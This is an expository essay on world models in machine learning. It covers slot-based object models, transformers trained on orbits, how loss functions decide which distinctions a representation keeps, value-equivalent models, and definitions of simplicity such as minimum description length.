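Somebody has to supply a graph network's entities, whereas an object-centred model is designed to find them. It compresses each image into a fixed number of vectors, called slots, which compete during training to account for different regions. A second network predicts how the slots will change. This can be a graph network, as in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), or a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which predicts each item in a sequence from the items before it.

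A slot-based model assumes that a scene divides into separate objects and that there are enough slots for them. Smoke and running water don't divide that way. Even for solid things, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* considers object discovery unreliable in clutter or when one object hides another. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a slot's number doesn't correspond to a place in the scene, which makes it hard to tell a drifting wall from a lost object. If there are more objects than slots, one slot can hold two objects, but slots and objects then no longer match one to one.

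*Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a system plans better when its slots separate objects well. In one simulated task, a disc had to push a T-shaped block into a target position, and the model had four slots. With the predictor and planner held fixed, success correlated at 0.96 with a score for how well the slots separated the objects. But the slots came from successive stages of training, so other qualities may have improved along with separation. In a more informative comparison of two slot-finding methods, the planner succeeded in 84.7% of trials with the method that separated objects cleanly and in 74.7% with one that spread them across slots. Clean separation was useful but not necessary, since the weaker method reached 85.3% when the researchers added readings of the disc's position and trained the predictor to fill in hidden slots.

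The same researchers compared their slot model with two models that have no slots. LeWM compresses the whole image into one vector and learns everything from the task's own data. DINO-WM uses a grid of features from a vision network pretrained on other images. When the objects changed colour, the slot model held up best, DINO-WM's success rate fell moderately, and LeWM's collapsed. On a second task, in which a robot arm moved a cube, the slot model and DINO-WM were about equally robust. The slot model also used pretrained features, so pretraining probably accounts for much of its advantage over LeWM. All three models failed when the block's shape changed, because shape affects how objects push each other, and representing objects separately did not teach the slot model the mechanics of contact.

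Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, found that the benefit of slots depends on how much data and computation are available. They trained networks to answer questions about images and tested them on unfamiliar combinations of familiar shapes, sizes and materials. On one data set with moderately varied training images, a small answering network scored 71.1% with 7 slots and 58.8% with the original 256 feature vectors. When a larger network trained on more varied images, it scored 82.5% with slots and 85.4% with the original features. We would expect this pattern if slots reduce the data and computation needed to find certain solutions without making any new ones possible. The test used still images, so it is only indirect evidence about world models.

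### How much of the past a network can use

A network's context length is the number of past steps it can take as input. If two histories match over those steps, the network must make the same prediction for both, which is why the repeating sequence 0, 0, 1, 1 requires a context of two symbols.

Video models have the same problem because a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) examined video world models on swinging objects, whose motion includes a nonlinear correction that accounted for only 0.74% of the squared displacement in two-second training clips. Five models reproduced the correction when given two seconds of history, but their results diverged without that history. Experiments on planetary orbits show, however, that a longer context is not always enough to produce the right variables.

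### Accurate orbits without a law of force

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (AU), where one AU is the average distance from the Earth to the sun. On new solar systems, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. For predictions one step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

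To test whether the network had also learned Newtonian mechanics, they devised an inductive bias probe, which examines how a network extrapolates after a little further training on new tasks. They propose a state, such as a planet's position, velocity and mass, and invent many small tasks whose answers depend only on that state. A network that has learned the state should tend to give the same answer to inputs that share a state and different answers to inputs that don't.

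In a simpler experiment, an agent moves left or right, or stays put, on a line of five squares. The researchers assigned 0 or 1 to each square at random, trained each network further on 100 labelled move sequences, and checked whether other sequences ending on the same square received the same answer. Both networks had always predicted legal moves, but on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer scored 0.48 and an LSTM scored 0.78. An LSTM is a recurrent network that carries a fixed-size memory from step to step, and a short summary of the past suits this problem well. On the board game Othello, the transformer scored higher, at 0.70 against 0.56 for the LSTM, so neither architecture was better at finding the state in general. The Othello networks also tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves.

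The orbit network did poorly on this probe. Across 100 tasks based on the Newtonian state, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. The researchers then trained it further to output the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it 1% of the true values, and its predictions for the rest were poor. Finally, they trained it on force magnitudes from about 10,000 systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data, on its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from all five samples when applied to a simple predictor that had access to the true state.

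That comparison favoured the simple predictor, which received the masses directly, while the transformer had to infer them from the orbits. A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a heavy star. The researchers partly dealt with this by including two true force values from every test system in the training data. They trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, but the search still gave a wrong law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

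Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence that the transformer lacks Newton's law. All five samples came from the same population of solar systems, and the same network made all the predictions. If those predictions followed no compact law, a search for a formula could easily return a different one for each sample even if the network's behaviour hadn't changed.

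### Coordinates in place of bins

Liu and colleagues traced part of the failure to tokenization. In Vafa and colleagues' network, a linear probe on the embeddings recovered each coordinate with an R² of only about 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters. In a simpler experiment with waves in one dimension, the map's error followed the rule

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^(1.33)

where D is the number of training tokens and V is the number of bins. By this rule, a network with 16 times as many bins needs about 25 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

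The bins lose very little information. Each is about 0.014 AU wide. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) put the mean squared error from rounding alone at about 0.000034 AU² in similar data. The main problem is that the model has to learn which bins are neighbours.

Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker", because a network can't work out gravitational force without accurate distances. A linear probe doesn't justify so strong a conclusion, since the map could be nonlinear, as they acknowledge. A network that predicts orbits with an R² above 0.9999 must have accurate information about position in some form, even if a linear probe doesn't detect it.

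They instead gave the network the coordinates as continuous numbers, so that it didn't have to learn a map. But the network's small errors grew as it fed its own predictions back in, and simulated planets often fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training made the network much more stable. With the best amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits than bins at every amount of data tested. Without noise, they could do worse than bins on large data sets, which may explain why Vafa and colleagues found that bins worked better.

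### Two positions or a hundred

Continuous coordinates and noise repaired the predictions, but the network still did not represent force precisely. Liu and colleagues then varied the context length and probed for force and for the shape of the ellipse. The best scores (R²) were roughly as follows:

| Context length | Force variables | Ellipse parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
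| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

An R² of 0.9 leaves 10% of the variation unexplained, 100 times as much as an R² of 0.999. Intermediate context lengths gave a steady transition between the two patterns. Liu and colleagues conclude that a short context produces a Newtonian world model and a long context produces a Keplerian one.

Neither context length makes the other description impossible. The long-context network could have ignored everything except the last two positions. The short-context network could have worked out the ellipse, because two close positions give the planet's approximate velocity v, and the orbit's size follows from

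1/a = 2/r − v²/GM

with GM fixed at 1 throughout the data. The context length must therefore have changed which solution was easier to learn.

Noise helps explain why. In the units of this experiment, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves about 0.2 per step. If each coordinate has random noise of 0.1, the displacement calculated from two positions has a typical error of 0.14 in each coordinate. A network given a hundred positions can average out much of this error by fitting one ellipse to all of them. Liu and colleagues found that networks with longer contexts predicted future positions more accurately, which they attribute to the Keplerian model's greater robustness to noise.

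An engineer who chose the context length by prediction error would therefore get the Keplerian network. Liu and colleagues prefer the Newtonian one because they expect a mechanism to generalize better to unfamiliar situations, but they call this speculation. They chose a context of two because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two positions. This restriction is much weaker than programming in the law, but it still gives the network part of the answer.

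### What the probes can show

Both descriptions could be partly read from each network, which isn't surprising because each description can be converted into the other. Force and the ellipse's parameters are also correlated, because planets on small orbits are generally subject to stronger forces. A linear probe can use these relations, and it can approximate a curved function reasonably well over a limited range. So an R² of 0.9 is weak evidence that a network represents a quantity separately.

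Even the score of 0.999 has a possible explanation that doesn't involve computing a force. Newton's rule for a short time step can be rearranged to give the acceleration:

[**r**(t+Δt) − 2**r**(t) + **r**(t−Δt)] / Δt²

This is a weighted sum of three positions. If a network's activations contain the last two positions and its prediction for the next, a linear probe can combine them to recover the two components of force approximately. This would work even if the network used an ellipse to make its prediction. But it doesn't explain why the magnitude of the force was also readable, so the network may well compute force or something close to it.

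Liu and colleagues did not test whether altering the activations that appear to encode force would bend the predicted orbit accordingly. They also did not apply the inductive bias probe that Vafa and colleagues' network had failed. Their short-context network might well learn to output forces from a few examples, because a linear readout already recovers them, but we don't know whether it would extrapolate from the Newtonian state on other tasks.

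### Other solar systems

Liu and colleagues simulated one planet around a fixed sun, with the same GM and the same time step in every orbit. Their two-position context depends on these constants. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the stars' masses varied from 0.5 to 5 times the sun's. Two positions can't determine the next one there, because a heavier star bends the path more. A third position would show how much the path bends, and hence the star's mass. The context length that encouraged a Newtonian solution in Liu and colleagues' data would therefore make accurate prediction impossible in Vafa and colleagues' data.

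Christou and colleagues studied a less uniform setting, with binned coordinates, varying masses and two time steps. They started with a transformer that predicted each planet's motion relative to its star and added a module resembling a graph network. The module computed a proposed movement for each body by summing over the other bodies, using each pair's separation and relative motion. With the module, the mean squared position error over 128 predicted steps fell from 0.203 to 0.063 AU². On rotated solar systems, it also beat an equally large module without the geometric structure in four of five training runs.

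The module that builds in relations between pairs improved the predictions but did not produce a force variable that a linear probe could find. The probe's normalized error for acceleration was 0.988 with the module and 0.987 without it, where always answering zero would score 1. The near-perfect force scores from the one-planet experiment do not carry over to this setting.

The networks had trained on one planet at a time, and all of them failed on systems with four. Without the pairwise module, the error was about 104 AU², slightly worse than the 97 AU² from assuming that the planets stay still. With the module, the error was about 50,000 AU². In the four-planet simulations, only the star's gravity acted on each planet, but the module added a contribution from every other body. It also received no masses, so it had no direct way to distinguish a star from a planet. Its sum over pairs had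 the right form for gravity, but the rule it learned for a star and one planet did not transfer to pairs of planets.

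## What a loss function tells a model to represent

A network that does not distinguish between two situations gives the same output in both. The loss function determines how much this increases the loss. If there is no increase, training does not push the network to distinguish them, even if its architecture could easily do so. Two networks with the same architecture and data can therefore group situations differently because their loss functions differ.

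Suppose a robot's camera takes black-and-white images of 64 × 64 pixels. Opening a door turns 200 pixels from dark to bright. A one-pixel lamp above the door lights up when somebody is waiting on the other side. A television shows noise, with each of its 1,000 pixels black or white at random in every frame. The door is open half the time, the lamp is lit half the time, and both rarely change.

### Reconstruction

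Reconstruction means rebuilding an image from a few latent variables, as in the research on disentanglement. The usual loss is the squared error summed over all pixels:

L = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, from 0 to 1, and x̂ᵢ is the network's output. If a network ignores the door, its best output for each door pixel is 0.5, which adds 0.25 per pixel to the loss, or 50 in total. Ignoring the noise adds 250, and ignoring the lamp adds 0.25.

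One yes-or-no variable for the door reduces the loss by the full 50, so a network with very few variables should represent the door first. After that, a variable for the lamp reduces the loss by 0.25, and so does a variable for any one of the television's pixels, so the loss gives the lamp no priority over any of a thousand meaningless pixels. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* repeats a common objection to such losses, that getting every pixel right wastes the network's capacity.

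The argument is weaker for a network that predicts the next frame from earlier ones. Nothing predicts the noise, so the network's best output for the television is a uniform grey. The error there is then 250 whatever the network represents, so storing the current noise would not reduce it. The noise takes up capacity mainly in models that reconstruct the frame they have just compressed.

### Next-token prediction

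Now suppose the robot's images become a sequence of tokens, one per pixel, and a network predicts each token from those before it. Language models use the same loss on text. The network turns the sequence so far, x, into a vector f(x), and has another vector g(y) for each possible next token y. Its probability for y is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all possible tokens y′. The loss is −log p(y | x) for the token that actually came next.

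The television adds 1,000 bits of loss per frame, and no representation can reduce that. Suppose the door stays as it was from one frame to the next with probability 0.99. A network that stores the door's state has an average loss of 0.08 bits on the first door pixel, while a network that doesn't has a loss of 1 bit. The other 199 door pixels follow from the first, so they add almost no loss in either case. If the lamp changes equally rarely, failing to store its state also adds 0.92 bits. Squared error made the door 200 times as important as the lamp, but this loss makes them equally important because it depends on how surprising a change is, not on how much of the image changes.

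The loss also limits how much two equally good networks can differ. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that, under a condition on the vectors g(y), two networks of this form that give exactly the same probabilities have representations related by an invertible linear map. The proof compares two possible next tokens, a and b. The sum in the formula cancels, which leaves

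log [p(a | x) / p(b | x)] = f(x)·(g(a) − g(b))

If the two networks assign the same probabilities, the left side is the same for both, so the right side is too. If f(x) has M coordinates, M pairs of tokens give M linear equations, which determine one network's f(x) from the other's as long as the differences g(a) − g(b) are linearly independent. This requirement, called the diversity condition, needs at least M + 1 tokens. GPT-2 has about 50,000, which is far more than that.

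The theorem relates two networks to each other, so it doesn't show whether either matches the world. The linear map between them can be any invertible one, so one network could store the door and the lamp in separate coordinates while another stored their sum and difference. The theorem also covers only f(x), the vector from which the network computes its probabilities, so the earlier layers can differ in other ways.

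*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the diversity condition and allows the two networks to have different numbers of coordinates. The linear relation then holds only for the parts of f(x) that affect the probabilities, and the rest can vary freely. In many language models, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, such linear properties hold either in every network with the same probabilities or in none. They also note that real language models may not have enough capacity to match the true distribution, and that a model of this form always gives some probability to sequences that never occur.

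The original theorem requires the two networks' probabilities to match exactly. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) showed in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two networks can have almost the same probabilities, and almost the lowest possible loss, while no linear map comes close to relating their representations. If a network gives the right answer a probability of 0.999999, the ratios between the wrong answers' probabilities barely affect the loss, but the theorem's proof relies on those ratios. Nielsen and colleagues also found such differences between the representations of image classifiers that performed about equally well on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

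*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) tries to connect the representation to the world. It assumes that latent concepts generate text and argues that, under certain conditions, f(x) is a linear function of the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the text so far. A model reading about the robot's room would then represent how likely the door is to be open. One condition is a relaxed version of the assumption that the text determines the concepts, but ordinary text often leaves them unclear.

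### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning gives a network two views of the same thing, called a positive pair, and trains it to pick the partner out from unrelated examples. The most common loss is InfoNCE:

L = −log [ exp(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ) / (exp(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(f(x)·f(xᵢ)/τ)) ]

Here x and x̃ are the positive pair, the xᵢ are the unrelated examples, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss responds to similarity.

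What the network keeps depends on how the designer makes the pairs. If x and x̃ are frames taken a second apart, the door is nearly always the same in both and the noise is different, so the door helps to match them but the noise doesn't. But designers often make pairs by augmentation, altering one image in two ways, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. Two altered copies of a single frame contain the same television noise wherever the crops overlap. No other frame has that pattern, so the noise is very useful for matching the copies, and the loss rewards the network for representing it.

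von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) analysed augmentation in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They divide the latent variables into content, which the augmentations never change, and style, which they may change. They proved that a network learns all the content and none of the style if it minimises the distance between the two views while spreading its outputs as widely as possible. InfoNCE does this approximately when there are many unrelated examples. The theorem assumes that latent variables determine the image through a smooth, invertible function, that every combination of their values is possible, that each style variable has some chance of changing, and that the designer knows how many content variables there are. It does not require the latent variables to be independent.

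The theorem guarantees only that the network separates content from style. The network may still encode the content with any invertible function, which can mix all the content variables together. Augmentations therefore help determine which variables count as content, but not how the representation divides that content into separate variables.

In experiments on rendered 3D objects, networks sometimes discarded information that the augmentations left unchanged. With small random crops as the only augmentation, background colour could be read perfectly from the representation, but a classifier identified the object with an accuracy of 0.14, about chance for seven kinds of object. When the researchers also distorted the colours, background colour almost disappeared from the representation (R² = 0.02) and accuracy rose to 1.00. The crops evidently showed enough to identify the object, and the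 first network probably did not encode it because background colour was an easier way to match the views.

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) obtained a more detailed result in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* by making stronger assumptions. They assumed that the true latent variables lie on a sphere, with every point equally likely, and that the partner z̃ of a point z has a probability proportional to exp(κ z·z̃). This means z̃ is usually close to z and varies equally in every direction around it. With infinitely many unrelated examples, the network that minimises InfoNCE then recovers the latent variables up to a rotation or reflection and an overall scale.

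The proof shows why choosing a loss function means making an assumption about the world. As the number of unrelated examples grows, minimising InfoNCE becomes equivalent to fitting a distribution of partners proportional to exp(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ) to the true one. Measuring similarity by f(x)·f(x̃) therefore assumes that partners vary equally in every direction. If the latent variables fill a box instead, and both the true distribution of partners and the loss depend on the sum of absolute differences along the axes, the network recovers the individual variables up to order and sign. Rotating the axes changes this sum, which makes it possible to identify the right ones.

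In simulations with ten latent variables, a linear map recovered the variables with an R² of 0.994 when the assumptions held and at least 0.98 under the violations listed alongside that result. Recovery of the individual variables was less reliable, and in some unbounded spaces their average correlation with the learned coordinates fell to between 0.44 and 0.60. Even linear recovery broke down when the overall distribution of latent values was narrower than the distribution of a single point's partners, because positive pairs were then no more alike than unrelated examples.

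### Prediction in latent space

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts the representation of the next frame in place of its pixels. If f is the network's encoder and P its predictor, the basic loss is

L = ‖P(f(xₜ)) − f(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Any part of the representation that depends on the television's noise makes f(xₜ₊₁) harder to predict, so the network can lower its loss by dropping that part. The door changes rarely and adds little to the loss, but the network can lower its loss further by dropping the door too. If f gives the same vector for every image, the prediction is always perfect and the loss is zero. This failure is called representation collapse.

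*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) contrasts training a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) with next-token prediction. A JEPA produces its own targets, so if its representation collapses and becomes the same for every input, the error in predicting the next representation falls to zero. In next-token prediction the targets come from the data, so the same collapse raises the loss to what a network would get from the tokens' overall frequencies.

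Designers therefore add something to prevent collapse. Some methods block part of the training signal or take the targets from a slowly changing copy of the encoder. VICReg requires each coordinate to vary and the coordinates to be uncorrelated. LeJEPA, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025, pushes the distribution of representations toward a standard Gaussian, which has the same spread in every direction.

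*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* analyses the case where this push succeeds completely. Let z and z′ be the world's latent variables in two consecutive frames and h(z) the resulting representation. The basic LeJEPA loss has no predictor, so training minimises

E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖², where h(z) has a standard Gaussian distribution

Suppose the latent variables are independent standard Gaussians and each has a correlation ρ from one frame to the next. Then h must be a rotation or reflection of z. Any coordinate of h splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, with shares w₁, w₂, w₃, … of its variance. Its correlation between frames is

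w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

which is highest when the coordinate is entirely linear. If the door's angle has ρ = 0.9, a coordinate equal to the angle adds 2(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 to the loss. A coordinate based on the squared angle adds 2(1 − 0.81) = 0.38, and one that carries only fresh noise adds 2.

The paper concludes that the network has to learn the full world model. This is too strong if learning the model includes separating its variables, because the learned representation can be rotated so that it mixes the door's angle with the robot's position. The disc example had the same ambiguity when size and brightness persisted equally. The paper also proves that planning works equally well in the rotated representation, but only for objectives that a rotation leaves unchanged, such as minimizing straight-line distance to a goal. An objective that depends only on the door's angle changes under rotation,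 so the planner would first have to find the direction in the representation that corresponds to that angle.

The simulations match the theorem closely, with an R² above 0.999 for up to 2,048 latent variables. In tests with a simulated two-joint robot arm, the fit was much worse when the data broke the theorem's assumptions. When the joint angles came from a Gaussian process with high correlation between frames, a linear map from the angles explained 95% of the variation in the representation. When the pairs of frames came from the movements of an arm trained to reach targets, it explained at most 50%. Those movements broke several assumptions at once, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the drop was due to non-Gaussian angles.

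### What the Gaussian regularizer assumes

The Gaussian distribution LeJEPA uses has no separate clusters or hard limits and is equally wide in every direction. It suits a variable like the position of a drifting object better than one like whether a door is open or shut. The main argument for using it is that important variables are often sums of many small influences, and such sums tend toward a Gaussian. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* proves that, in the class of worlds it considers, only Gaussian latent variables guarantee linear recovery. But its proof for Gaussian worlds only requires the representation's coordinates to be uncorrelated and have variance 1, which VICReg encourages. The full Gaussian penalty may still have practical advantages, since it worked over a wider range than VICReg when the true variables had heavier tails than a Gaussian.

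The penalty can also make a network keep noise. *Good Views Are Not Enough* (Xu, 2026) gives an example that we can restate using the door and a television with only two patterns. The door stays as it was from one view to the next with probability 3/4, while the television's pattern is drawn independently for each view. A one-coordinate representation that ignores the television has at most two values, which fit a bell curve poorly. If the network instead outputs 0.1 or 1.3 when the door is open and −0.1 or −1.3 when it is shut, depending on the television's pattern, the four values fit the curve much better. This representation has a prediction error of 0.30 and a total loss below 0.369. Every representation that ignores the television has a total loss above 0.417, so any representation with the lowest possible loss must depend on the television.

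In a larger example with 513 scenes, a representation made entirely of noise has a loss of 1.27, while any representation made entirely of scene information has a loss of at least 2.18. But Xu proves only that noise accounts for more than 0.015% of the variance at the optimum, and noise at that level would hardly matter in practice. The examples also depend on discrete scenes and on particular values of the penalty weight and the number of samples. They show that these losses aren't guaranteed to discard noise, but not that large trained JEPAs retain much of it.

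Later work changes other parts of the method. LeWorldModel, the LeWM of the block-pushing experiments, adds actions to LeJEPA. Xu describes KerJEPA, which estimates the Gaussian penalty in other ways, and LRC-JEPA, which separates the dynamics of a scene from leftover context. Models that include actions can also avoid collapse by predicting which action led from one frame to the next. For the robot, that would favour representing the door, which it can push, over the television, which it can't affect.

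### Value-equivalent models

A robot that only needs to get through the door could ignore almost everything else in the room. MuZero, a system that learned to play chess, Go and Atari games, uses a model of this kind. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that MuZero learns to predict rewards, values and improved policies, and does not try to reconstruct observations perfectly. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a value is the total reward that the system expects from a situation onward. In simplified form, MuZero's loss over K imagined steps is

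L = Σₖ [(rₖ − r̂ₖ)² + (vₖ − v̂ₖ)²] + a term for the policy

where r̂ₖ and v̂ₖ are the reward and value that the model predicts after k actions. The value targets vₖ come from a search through possible sequences of actions.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes what such a loss asks of a model. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a value to each state, the true environment gives an expected result of

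E[r + γ v(s′)]

where s′ is the next state and γ discounts later rewards. A model is value-equivalent to the environment if it gives the same result for every policy and value function in some chosen set. It may be wrong about everything else. The robot's model can leave out the television, and also the lamp if the person waiting makes no difference to its reward. If the robot has never received a reward, a model that always predicts zero fits the reward and value terms perfectly, so this loss can fail to preserve distinctions too.

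Suppose that after a push the door is open, ajar or shut with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. If these outcomes are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to the robot, the expected value is 0.5. A model in which the door always ends up ajar also gives 0.5, so it is value-equivalent for this task. In a second task, the robot has to hold a cable in a narrow gap, so ajar is worth 1 and the other outcomes 0. The true expected value is now 0.2, but the false model gives 1. Only the true probabilities give the correct expected value for both tasks.

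*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as we add policies and value functions, until only the true transition probabilities remain. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) notes that a model must get the values right for every deterministic policy to guarantee optimal planning. MuZero learns from the actions it has taken (*Proper Value Equivalence*, 2021), so nothing ensures that its model is right about very different behaviour.

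### Broad data and many tasks

The cable example suggests an objection to giving the loss function so much weight. If a system trains on enough tasks, almost every difference between situations will matter to at least one of them, so a model that ignores any of these differences will do badly on some task. A language model trained on broad text, for example, has to predict sentences about doors, lamps and televisions. Some experiments also support the idea that separately trained networks converge on similar representations. Roeder and colleagues found that the networks' representations came closer to being linear transformations of each other with more data, larger networks and longer training. Nielsen and colleagues found greater agreement between wider networks on artificial data.

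These experiments compared networks trained with the same loss, so they don't show that different losses lead to the same representation. More data can't restore a distinction that the loss rewards a network for dropping. If augmentations always change an object's colour, colour doesn't help a contrastive network reduce its loss, however many images it trains on.

Xu tested how much this can matter when a later task needs the discarded information. The task was to predict a token that depended on both a scene and a second variable, which a JEPA treats as noise because it changes between views. Xu compared a network trained as a JEPA with uncorrelated outputs to one trained on the tokens themselves. The JEPA represented the scene more accurately, with an error of 0.004. But a linear classifier that read its representation, with slight noise added, had a loss of 0.674 on the tokens, barely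 better than the 0.693 from guessing. The token-trained network's loss was 0.387. However, that network was trained on the test task, and in a small check where the second variable didn't affect the tokens, the JEPA did slightly better.

Broad training therefore makes the choice of loss less important for the partition only if the added tasks penalize the model for ignoring distinctions it would otherwise lose. Broad training does less to determine the factorization. The cable task ruled out a false model of the door, but the robot could still store the true probabilities in many different sets of variables. Under the next-token theorem, even two networks that agree perfectly on every sentence can have representations that differ by any invertible linear map, so choosing between their variables requires another criterion, such as simplicity.

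## What "simplest suitable ontology" can mean

The commenter wanted the simplest ontology adequate for a task. Looking for one requires specifying the task, how much error is acceptable and how to measure simplicity. Different choices favour different ontologies, even for a function of one variable.

### What an ontology has to be suitable for

Suppose a learner has to reproduce y = x² for x between 0 and 1. Written as a polynomial, this takes a single term. A learner that can only join straight lines can only approximate the curve, for example with ten pieces connecting the points (0, 0), (0.1, 0.01), (0.2, 0.04) and so on up to (1, 1). The pieces have slopes 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and so on up to 1.9. Each piece is furthest from the curve at its midpoint, where the gap is 0.1²/4 = 0.0025.

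With n pieces, the largest error is 1/(4n²). One piece, the line y = x, is enough for a task that tolerates an error of 0.25, but keeping the error to one in a million takes 500 pieces. So the number of pieces needed depends on how much error the task tolerates.

The range of the task matters too. Continuing the last piece to x = 2 gives 1 + 1.9 = 2.9, while x² gives 4. At x = 10 they give 18.1 and 100. Measurements between 0 and 1 that are only accurate to 0.0025 can't reliably show which continuation is right. The straight one would be correct if the numbers came from a tax schedule with ten bands and the top rate applied to all further income.

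### Measures that disagree

People measure simplicity by the length of a description, the number of variables, sparsity, computing time or, for formulas, polynomial degree. These measures disagree even about two short polynomials:

| Measure | x⁶⁴ | 1 + x + x² + x³ |
|---|---|---|
| Number of variables | 1 | 1 |
| Polynomial degree | 64 | 3 |
| Nonzero coefficients (sparsity) | 1 | 4 |
| Characters, typed as x^64 and 1+x+x^2+x^3 | 4 | 11 |
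| Multiplications needed to compute it | 6 | 2 |

Sparsity and length favour x⁶⁴, while degree and computing time favour the cubic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity*, the statistician Harold Jeffreys combined several features by giving each law a prior probability of 2^(−k), where k is the sum of the law's order as a differential equation, its degree and the absolute values of its coefficients. This makes k 65 for x⁶⁴ and 7 for the cubic, so the cubic's prior probability is 2⁵⁸ times as high.

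Statisticians more often count adjustable parameters, but they disagree about how heavily to penalize each one. With 1,000 data points, an extra parameter must raise the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by 1 to be worthwhile under the Akaike Information Criterion and by about 3.5 under the Bayesian Information Criterion. The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober see no real conflict, because the Akaike criterion is for predicting accurately and the Bayesian one is for judging which model is probably true. On their view, how simple a model should be depends on what it is for.

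Models with the same number of parameters can also differ in flexibility. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald compares two models of how physical intensity relates to perceived intensity, y = ax^b and y = a ln(x + b), each with added noise. Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated many samples of four points from the logarithmic model and fitted both models to each sample. The power law still fitted better in 67% of the trials.

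A new definition can lower any of these counts without removing any complexity. The physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that we could write all the laws of physics as U = 0, if we define U as the sum of the squared violations of every law. The equation has one variable and one term, but the definition of U still contains all the laws. A fair measure has to include the complexity of the definitions.

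### Description length

Kolmogorov complexity includes that cost by counting everything in a program. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here U is a fixed general-purpose programming language, U(p) is the output of program p, and |p| is the program's length in bits. Grünwald's example is a 10,000-bit sequence that repeats 0001. A one-line loop prints it, so its complexity is low. If the bits come from coin tosses, the shortest program has to contain the whole sequence, so it will almost certainly be about as long. No algorithm can find the shortest program for every sequence, so nobody can use K directly to choose a model.

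The minimum description length (MDL) principle is a practical substitute, which *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) traces to a 1978 paper by Jorma Rissanen. Its simplest form is a two-part code. From a set of candidate hypotheses, it selects the H that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis H, and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data D using H. If H assigns probabilities to data, then L(D|H) = −log₂ P(D|H). For a network that predicts tokens, this is the total next-token loss in bits.

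In the process where a 1 is always followed by a 0, a predictor that separates the two causal states saves about 0.25 bits per symbol over one that merges them. If describing two states takes 50 bits more than describing one, the two-state model gives the shorter total description only after about 200 symbols. If a 1 could follow a 1 with probability 0.49, separating the states would save only about 0.00007 bits per symbol, and it would take around 700,000 symbols to make up the 50 bits. MDL therefore doesn't need a designer to choose the tolerated error, because the amount of data determines which distinctions shorten the total description.

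As a result, the selected ontology can grow as data accumulates. Grünwald describes a learner that fits polynomials to noisy values of the exponential function between −1 and 1. No polynomial equals that function, so MDL selects higher degrees as the sample grows. He argues that preferring simple models is a good strategy when data is scarce, and that a learner can use it without assuming the world is simple.

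The weak point is L(H), because the same hypothesis can be short in one code and long in another. Later versions of MDL compare whole families of models instead of describing individual hypotheses, and they penalize each family according to how many distinguishable hypotheses it contains. This correctly makes the power law more complex than the logarithm. But people still have to list the families, so the method can only choose between ontologies they have already proposed.

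### Changing the programming language

K also depends on the choice of programming language. The invariance theorem limits how much this matters. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant c such that for all data x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter, which is a program in A that runs programs written in B. Adding the interpreter to the shortest B program for x gives an A program for x, so K_A(x) exceeds K_B(x) by at most the interpreter's length. The same argument works with A and B swapped, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

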